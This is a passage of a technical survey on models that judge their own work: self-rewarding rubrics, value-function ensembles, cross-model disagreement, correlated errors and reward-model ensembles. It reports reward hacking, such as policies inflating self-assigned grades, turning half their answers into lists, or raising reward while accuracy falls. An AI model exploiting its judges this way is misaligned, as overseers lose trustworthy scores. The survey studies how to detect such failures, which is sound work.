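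Using the implicit reward as the judge removes the frozen copy's influence, but the implicit reward may also be a poor judge. Xu and colleagues tested a version of it on the same choice among four next steps, scoring each step by how much more likely reinforcement learning had made it. Accuracy averaged 63.5%, lower than choosing at random and well below the 72.3% of the network trained explicitly to predict progress. The implicit reward equals the reward used in training only if the policy is optimal. A signal about complete answers may also be a poor guide to single steps.

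### One model writes the answers and the marking criteria

DPO still relies on human comparisons, but self-rewarding language models grade their own answers, usually with a fixed prompt, and train on the results. The risk is that the grades rise far above the quality of the answers, as Africa and Ting demonstrated with a model that graded its own summaries.

In *EVOLM*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2026) keep a separate judge but have the trained model do most of the evaluation. Their 8-billion-parameter model both answers questions and writes a rubric, or list of marking criteria, for each question. A frozen 1.7-billion-parameter judge applies the rubric. For 50 steps, the model learns to write answers that score well. For the next 50, it learns to write rubrics that help the judge score the model's recent answers higher than its earlier ones.

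The method assumes that newer answers are better than older ones, instead of using human preferences. This assumption could fail badly. If the answers were only getting longer, a rubric that rewarded length would separate new from old just as well. The benchmark results suggest that the assumption held well enough in these runs.

| Source of the policy's reward | Accuracy on RewardBench 2 | Policy's average on 12 benchmarks |
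|---|---|---|
| Rubrics from GPT-4.1 | 36.6% | 66.7% |
| Rubrics from the untrained 8-billion-parameter model | 26.2% | 67.5% |
| Skywork, a conventional reward model | 86.4% | 59.7% |
| EvoLM with one model in both roles | 46.0% | 69.3% |
| EvoLM with two separate models | 48.4% | 69.3% |

The conventional reward model was by far the most accurate judge on the standard test but trained the weakest policy, another case of objective mismatch. Using one model for both roles halved the memory needed and did not change the policy's score. Training the rubric writer first and the policy afterwards reached at most 68.3%, so alternating their training added about one point.

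Alternating on a fixed schedule wastes some of the training. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, ran a version of EvoLM for 1,000 steps. By the end, the judge gave the same score to every answer in 44% of groups, and such groups provide no training signal for GRPO. Their method, RACE, skips a group if its answers are nearly identical. If the answers differ but the rubric scores them the same, RACE saves two of them for training the rubric writer. It switches to training the rubric writer when too many groups have uniformly high scores, and switches back when the rubrics stop improving.

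RACE averaged 73.0% on eight benchmarks, compared with 71.3% for EvoLM. The comparison omits HumanEval+, the coding test on which EvoLM had its largest lead over other methods. RACE takes the order of each saved pair from the rubric that has just failed. If that rubric gave both answers the same score, the order is arbitrary, but RACE still rewards the new rubric for reproducing it. This doesn't seem to have ruined the rubrics, whose accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 49.2%.

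### A coding model that drifted

SPARK, a framework designed for reasoning tasks, trains one model to solve problems and to judge and repair its own solutions. In *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*, Batjargal and Tomuro (2026) adapted it to programming. They took a 3-billion-parameter coding model and trained only an *adapter*, a set of added weights that made up about 1% of the total.

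In the execution-only run, the model wrote several programs for each problem, unit tests scored them and GRPO updated the adapter. In the co-training run, the same programs also supplied examples for two more tasks: choosing the better of two programs, and correcting a failed program after seeing its error message. All three tasks updated the same adapter. After five rounds, the results were as follows:

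| Model | HumanEval | New problems from the training benchmark | Training problems | KL divergence from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 79.6% | 63.4% | – | – |
| Execution only | 79.6% | 63.6% | 67.2% | 0.0024 |
| Co-training | 77.1% | 62.8% | 65.7% | 0.0822 |

The co-trained model had moved about 34 times as far from the original by KL divergence, despite a stronger KL penalty in training. During training, the average length of its programs fell from 185 tokens to 95, while the execution-only model's stayed near 180. Batjargal and Tomuro call this *single-adapter policy drift*. They suggest that tasks with such different outputs, from whole programs to one-token verdicts, pulled the shared weights in different directions.

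The drift is clear, but we can't tell how much it hurt performance. The HumanEval scores differ by about four of 164 problems, and each method was run only once. The execution-only model reached 81.6% at round four, then fell back to exactly the untrained model's score at round five, so neither method ended that round with an improvement on HumanEval.

The cause of the drift is also uncertain. The co-trained model received more updates, and no execution-only run matched that number. The repair task had 20 times the weight of the comparison task, and the researchers left out SPARK's third task, judging a single program, so the experiment mostly tested whether learning to repair code interferes with writing it. When none of the model's attempts had passed, the repair examples used the benchmark's own solution. If those solutions were shorter than the model's usual programs, imitating them would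 have shortened its output without any conflict between acting and judging. The model didn't get better at repairs either, fixing 4 of 34 failed programs before training and 3 of 36 after six rounds. Batjargal and Tomuro propose giving each role its own adapter but did not test this.

### Sharing weights, objectives and evidence

These systems combine acting and judging in different ways. The most visible is sharing weights, where one network does both. EvoLM provides the cleanest test of this because it compares one-model and two-model versions, which produced equally good policies. The coding study doesn't contradict that result. EvoLM trained both roles by reinforcement learning on the model's own outputs, which may disturb a model less than imitating supplied solutions and verdicts.

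When the *objectives* are merged, a single loss trains both roles. In DPO, raising an answer's implicit reward is the same change as making the answer more likely relative to the frozen copy. The policy therefore always pursues its implicit reward, but engineers can't correct that reward without changing the policy. They lose the separate objective that Leike and colleagues wanted to be able to examine. EvoLM shares weights but keeps the objectives separate, with one reward for telling answers apart and another for meeting the criteria. Rodriguez and colleagues' method lies in between. It trains the generator to follow the validator, so the validator's errors become part of the generator's target.

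Merging *sources of evidence* means that the judge has no information that the actor lacks. This matters most for catching mistakes, and it doesn't depend on how many networks there are. In one geometry problem, EvoLM's rubric put most of its weight on a criterion that correctly stated the expected answer, a maximum area of 144. If the model had miscalculated, its rubric would probably have contained the same wrong number, and the frozen judge would have marked correct answers down. The judge is a separate network, but on this question its evidence came from the model it was judging. The coding model, by contrast, shared one adapter between its roles but learned from the results of unit tests, which its own beliefs couldn't affect.

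RLCER also has one model answer questions and write rubrics, and it uses known answers to check which rubrics are useful. In Li and colleagues' comparison, its policy averaged 66.7%, compared with 69.3% for EvoLM. Checking rubrics against independent evidence therefore doesn't guarantee a better policy, and RLCER can do it only for questions with known answers.

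## When is disagreement between models a useful warning?

A judge can catch an actor's mistakes only if it doesn't make the same ones. Suppose two judges answer the same yes-or-no questions, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of questions, and they disagree on the 18% where exactly one is wrong. An engineer who checks every disagreement will then find nine-tenths of either judge's errors. If their errors are identical, both are wrong on the same 10% of questions, so they never disagree and the engineer finds none of their errors.

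Real judges fall somewhere in between. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often two models are wrong together:

$$F = p_1 p_2 + \rho \sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two error rates and $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors. For the two judges, $F$ is 0.01 + 0.09$\rho$.

| Correlation of errors | Judges disagree | Both wrong | Share of agreed answers that are wrong |
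|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 1% | 1.2% |
| 0.3 | 12.6% | 3.7% | 4.2% |
| 1 | 0% | 10% | 10% |

The rate of disagreement doesn't determine how reliable an agreed answer is. Two independent judges that are each wrong on 7% of questions would disagree on 13%, about as often as the judges in the middle row, but would both be wrong on only 0.5%.

### Many value estimates from one agent

An agent with a world model and a value function can look for disagreement without a second judge. Filos and colleagues do this in four steps:

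1. Apply the value function directly to the current situation. At the taxi's junction, this gave 7.
2. Roll the world model forward one step, and add the predicted reward to the discounted value of the predicted situation. This gave 4.6.
3. Roll it forward two steps and finish with the value function again. If the predicted rewards are 1 and 2 and the situation after them is worth 3, the estimate is 1 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 3 = 5.23.
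4. Continue to a chosen depth, then measure the spread of the estimates. These three have an average of 5.6 and a standard deviation of 1.0.

An ensemble is normally a set of separately trained networks that do the same job. Filos and colleagues call their set of estimates an *implicit value ensemble* because they all come from one world model and one value function. The estimates differ because the first uses only the value function, while later ones depend increasingly on the world model. Training pulls all of them towards the rewards the agent collected, so they should agree in familiar situations but can disagree elsewhere.

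In five video games with computer-generated levels, the spread between the estimates was larger on levels the agent had never seen, and it shrank when the researchers trained the agent on more levels. The researchers had added fixed random networks to the agent's reward and value predictions to make the estimates differ more in unfamiliar situations, so the warning may be weaker in an agent without them.

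An agent can add a multiple of the spread to the average estimate. A positive multiple makes the agent seek out uncertain situations, and a negative one makes it avoid them. Filos and colleagues tested a positive multiple on a simulated walking robot, in a task with a maximum score of 1,000. They removed all rewards below a threshold, so the robot had to explore more before it found any.

| What guided the robot's actions | Score with threshold 0.3 | Score with threshold 0.5 |
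|---|---|---|
| Learned policy alone | 570 | 80 |
| Average of the implicit ensemble | 690 | 210 |
| Average plus spread | 1,000 | 330 |
| Average plus spread of separately trained value functions | 980 | 280 |

With the higher threshold, about half of the improvement came from planning with the average, and the rest came from seeking out disagreement. The implicit ensemble did about as well as separately trained value functions; the differences in the last two rows are within the noise of three runs.

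The safety test used a much simpler setting, a grid of 25 squares, and the agent's training data left out one corner. Filos and colleagues then raised the chance of a move being replaced by a random one from 10% to 50%. An agent that always chose the action with the smallest spread was less likely than a random agent to enter the unfamiliar corner. The grid contained no hazards, so the experiment did not show that avoiding unfamiliar squares kept the agent safe.

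In planning, the researchers used the average of the estimates and ignored the spread. In four of five simplified Atari games, an agent that learned from the average beat agents that used only the one-step or only the five-step estimate. In the fifth, it tied with the one-step agent. In Breakout, it scored 22.0, compared with 13.8 for the one-step agent and 4.2 for the five-step agent. This suggests that averaging partly cancels the estimates' errors, as it should if the estimates err in different ways.

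### Training the gap away

Several of the same researchers also worked on the opposite approach, which tries to remove the gap between the world model and the value function. Farquhar and colleagues train the agent on real experience as usual and add a penalty for the gap along imagined trajectories. An older method, Dyna, adjusts only the value function to fit the world model.

They tested both on five Atari games and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. The update that had worked in small problems, moving the direct estimate towards the look-ahead figure, also sped up learning in five of the six games. Dyna made the agent worse. Adjusting both sides freely also made it worse, probably because the two components ended up agreeing trivially, such as by predicting zero everywhere. The best version also modestly improved the median score across 57 Atari games and played better Go on a small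 board.

So removing the gap can make an agent better, but it also makes a small gap weaker evidence of accuracy. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (2022) shows that a smaller gap in every situation doesn't guarantee a smaller error in any of them. Even with a perfect world model, if the value function is wrong by $\Delta(s)$ in situation $s$ and by $\Delta(s')$ in the next, the gap is only

$$\Delta(s) - \gamma\,\Delta(s')$$

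Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 and one value function is too high by 10 in every situation. Its gap is 10 − 9 = 1 everywhere. A second value function is wrong by only 1, but its error alternates between too high and too low from one situation to the next, so its gap has size 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. Training that minimised only the gap would favour the first function, even though its errors are ten times as large.

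Training for consistency can also spread an error from one component to another. When Farquhar and colleagues tested their self-consistency update on small problems, starting with a noisy reward model, it lost effectiveness faster than Dyna did. Dyna passes the reward model's errors only to the value function, whereas the self-consistency update can also pass them to the predicted transitions. The components may then agree because they share an error.

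Gorbett and colleagues found a similar effect in language models. They used pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If two models both accept both claims, they share an error, and an engineer can detect it without knowing which claim is true. If both accept only the false claim, the engineer can't detect the error this way. The researchers applied this check to probes that read the models' internal activity. For probes trained on one claim from each pair, it exposed between 20% and 98% of shared errors, depending on the data and the type of probe. For probes trained on both claims, which contradicted themselves less, the range was 5% to 77%.

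Filos and colleagues avoid the problem by using the gap to decide where to collect data. If the taxi drives the ring road and the real rewards correct one of the estimates, the resulting agreement is good evidence that the estimates are accurate. Agreement is weaker evidence if the gap closed because training penalised disagreement. The same caution applies to Rodriguez and colleagues' method, which trains a language model to give answers that match its own judgements.

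Consistency training may not remove the warning completely, though. The walking robot's learning algorithm already fitted its value function to its world model, and the remaining spread still helped it explore. Engineers who want both benefits could also train a second value function only on real rewards and compare it with the others.

### When a second model finds an answer surprising

Language models can be confidently wrong, and a model's own uncertainty can't reveal such errors. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, have a second model, the verifier, read the answer and measure how improbable it finds each token. For an answer of $T$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$ to prompt $x$, the score is

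$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_{\text{verifier}}(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\Big)$$

If a model outputs 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War, and the verifier gives that one-token answer a probability of 2%, the score is 50. An answer with a probability of 80% would score 1.25. The check takes little compute because the verifier processes the answer in a single pass and generates no text.

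On multiple-choice questions, a wrong answer had a higher disagreement score than a correct one 73% of the time. The first model's own uncertainty was higher for the wrong answer about 60% of the time, and random guessing would give 50%. Disagreement had a smaller advantage on school maths problems, at 62% compared with 58%. On trivia questions without a reference passage, the model's own uncertainty was slightly better. All the models had at most 8 billion parameters.

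The check failed when the two models had similar gaps in their knowledge. For one pair whose accuracy on trivia differed by only one percentage point, the figure was 42%, worse than guessing. An alternative that takes more computation is to have the verifier answer the question too and compare the two answers. This raised the figure from 62% to 90% on the maths problems but made almost no difference on multiple-choice questions.

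### Do different models make different mistakes?

Models from different companies can still make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied how often models' errors match, using two public leaderboards with 420 entries in total. On one, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Wrong answers matched more often between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A newer benchmark, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), reports that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

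Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent judges a panel of nine models from seven families was worth. If the average correlation between the errors of $k$ judges is $\bar\phi$, the effective number is

$$\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar\phi}$$

The average correlation was 0.391, which makes nine judges about as informative as 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. But the "right" answer was whatever most of 100 people chose, and some questions divided them, so some of the shared errors may have been reasonable minority views.

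The formula at the start of this section helps explain why mixing model families achieves so little. In one of Gorbett and colleagues' comparisons, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose slightly. Over half of these joint errors would have occurred even if the models' errors had been independent, because each model was often wrong. A more accurate checker reduces both terms in the formula, so improving the checker's accuracy can matter more than choosing one from a different family.

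### Ensembles of reward models

Shared errors matter more when a policy is trained to maximize the judges' scores, because training pushes it toward answers that they all overrate. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues studied this in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) with ensembles of five reward models. They pretrained five copies of a language model from different random starting points, then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same human comparisons.

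All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they disagreed about optimised answers. When two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 summaries, they picked different ones more than half the time. Models that shared their pretraining were more alike. Similarly, Liu and colleagues' two small critics barely differed until they were trained on different data.

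The ensembles helped a program pick the best of many summaries. Its pick beat an ordinary summary 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared pretraining, and 90% with an ensemble whose members didn't. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons, so it may have shared some of the smaller models' errors. A separate language model found more signs of reward hacking after reinforcement learning.

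Some reward hacks got high scores from every model in the ensemble. In the training data for a chatbot, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After training against the ensemble, about 50% of the chatbot's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length when the ensemble rewarded quality, and became shorter and less specific when it rewarded factual accuracy. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models disagree about borderline cases but extrapolate in the same wrong direction when answers are very unlike their training data. If so, an ensemble is least likely to give a warning when the policy's answers are furthest from that data.

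Afrin and Shihab (2026) later proved, in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, that judges' scores alone can't reveal an error that all the judges share. Suppose three judges score an answer 7, 7 and 8. Its true quality may be 7, with one judge slightly too generous, or it may be 4, with all three far too generous. The scores are the same in both cases, so no way of combining them can show which is true.

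Averaging removes only the errors that judges don't share. If the shared error has variance $\sigma_c^2$ and each of $J$ judges adds an independent error with variance $\sigma_u^2$, the error of the average has variance

$$v = \sigma_c^2 + \frac{\sigma_u^2}{J}$$

If scoring errors follow a bell curve with variance $v$, the top score among $K$ answers overstates that answer's quality by at most $\sqrt{2v \log K}$ on average. Suppose the error that all judges share and the error specific to each judge both have variance 0.5. With one judge and 32 answers, the limit is 2.6. Averaging infinitely many judges lowers it to 1.9, but searching 1,024 answers raises it back to 2.6, so a larger search can cancel the entire benefit of adding judges.

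*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) reports a similar result for trained policies. If the reward models in an ensemble are right on average, the policy's true reward approaches the best achievable as models are added, and the shortfall is proportional to one over the square root of their number. If the models share a bias, training converges on the policy that is optimal under the biased reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports such a failure on maths problems. The reward was smoother with several evaluators than with one, but late in training it kept rising while the share of correct answers fell.

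### What to do about a warning

One response is *pessimism*, which lowers an answer's score when the reward models disagree about it. Suppose three reward models score one answer 9, 7 and 5, and another 6, 6 and 6. The first answer has the higher average, but a pessimistic rule that ranks answers by their lowest score would choose the second. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) uses the lowest score in an ensemble. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) instead replaces the single score with a probability distribution and derives a cautious reward from it.

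Pessimism requires no human time, but it rejects good answers merely because they are unusual. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, using the lowest score generally worked less well than using the average or the median. Afrin and Shihab compared several rules for choosing among 32 answers to maths problems, and none did detectably better than the plain average. Choosing by the average gave a correct answer for 10% of problems, although about 37% had a correct answer among the 32. Caution can also cause problems later. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that training a model more conservatively on existing data can increase reward hacking when the model later trains on its own new answers.

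A system can also abstain when its judges disagree. If the two judges in the middle row of the first table answer only when they agree, the error rate falls from 10% to 4.2%, but 12.6% of questions go unanswered. The first judge would have been right on half of those. Abstaining suits a chatbot better than a taxi, which still has to act when it is halfway across a junction. The taxi needs a fallback, such as slowing down and pulling over, that is safe even in unfamiliar conditions.

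*Asking a person* recovers some of the lost answers. Bobu and colleagues, for example, suggest that a robot should stop and ask about a correction that none of its hypotheses explains. But reviewing answers takes people's time. At the same 12.6% rate of disagreement, a service that gives a million answers a day would send 126,000 of them to reviewers. The reviewers also need to know something the models don't, or they may approve the same mistakes.

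*Gathering data* is the only one of these responses that can correct the models. It works well in a simulator, where a robot can fall over without damage, but a taxi shouldn't cross a bridge to find out whether it holds. An agent should therefore seek out disagreement between its models during practice and avoid it on the road. Choosing data by disagreement may not help reward models much. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving, in which comparisons chosen by an ensemble's disagreement improved a reward model no more than randomly chosen ones. The ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its errors. Eisenstein and colleagues note that its members shared the same pretrained model.

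These responses start only when the models disagree, so reviewers also need to check some of the answers the models agree on. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to rank claims that two models had both accepted by how suspicious they were. Depending on the dataset, 31–48% of the most suspicious tenth were false, compared with 5–18% of a random sample. The detector was much less reliable on kinds of data it hadn't trained on, and a probe trained simply to recognise true statements ranked the claims better. Checking a random sample finds fewer errors per hour than checking the top-ranked claims, but it lets engineers estimate how often both models are wrong about the same claim, which they can't do from the models' own scores.
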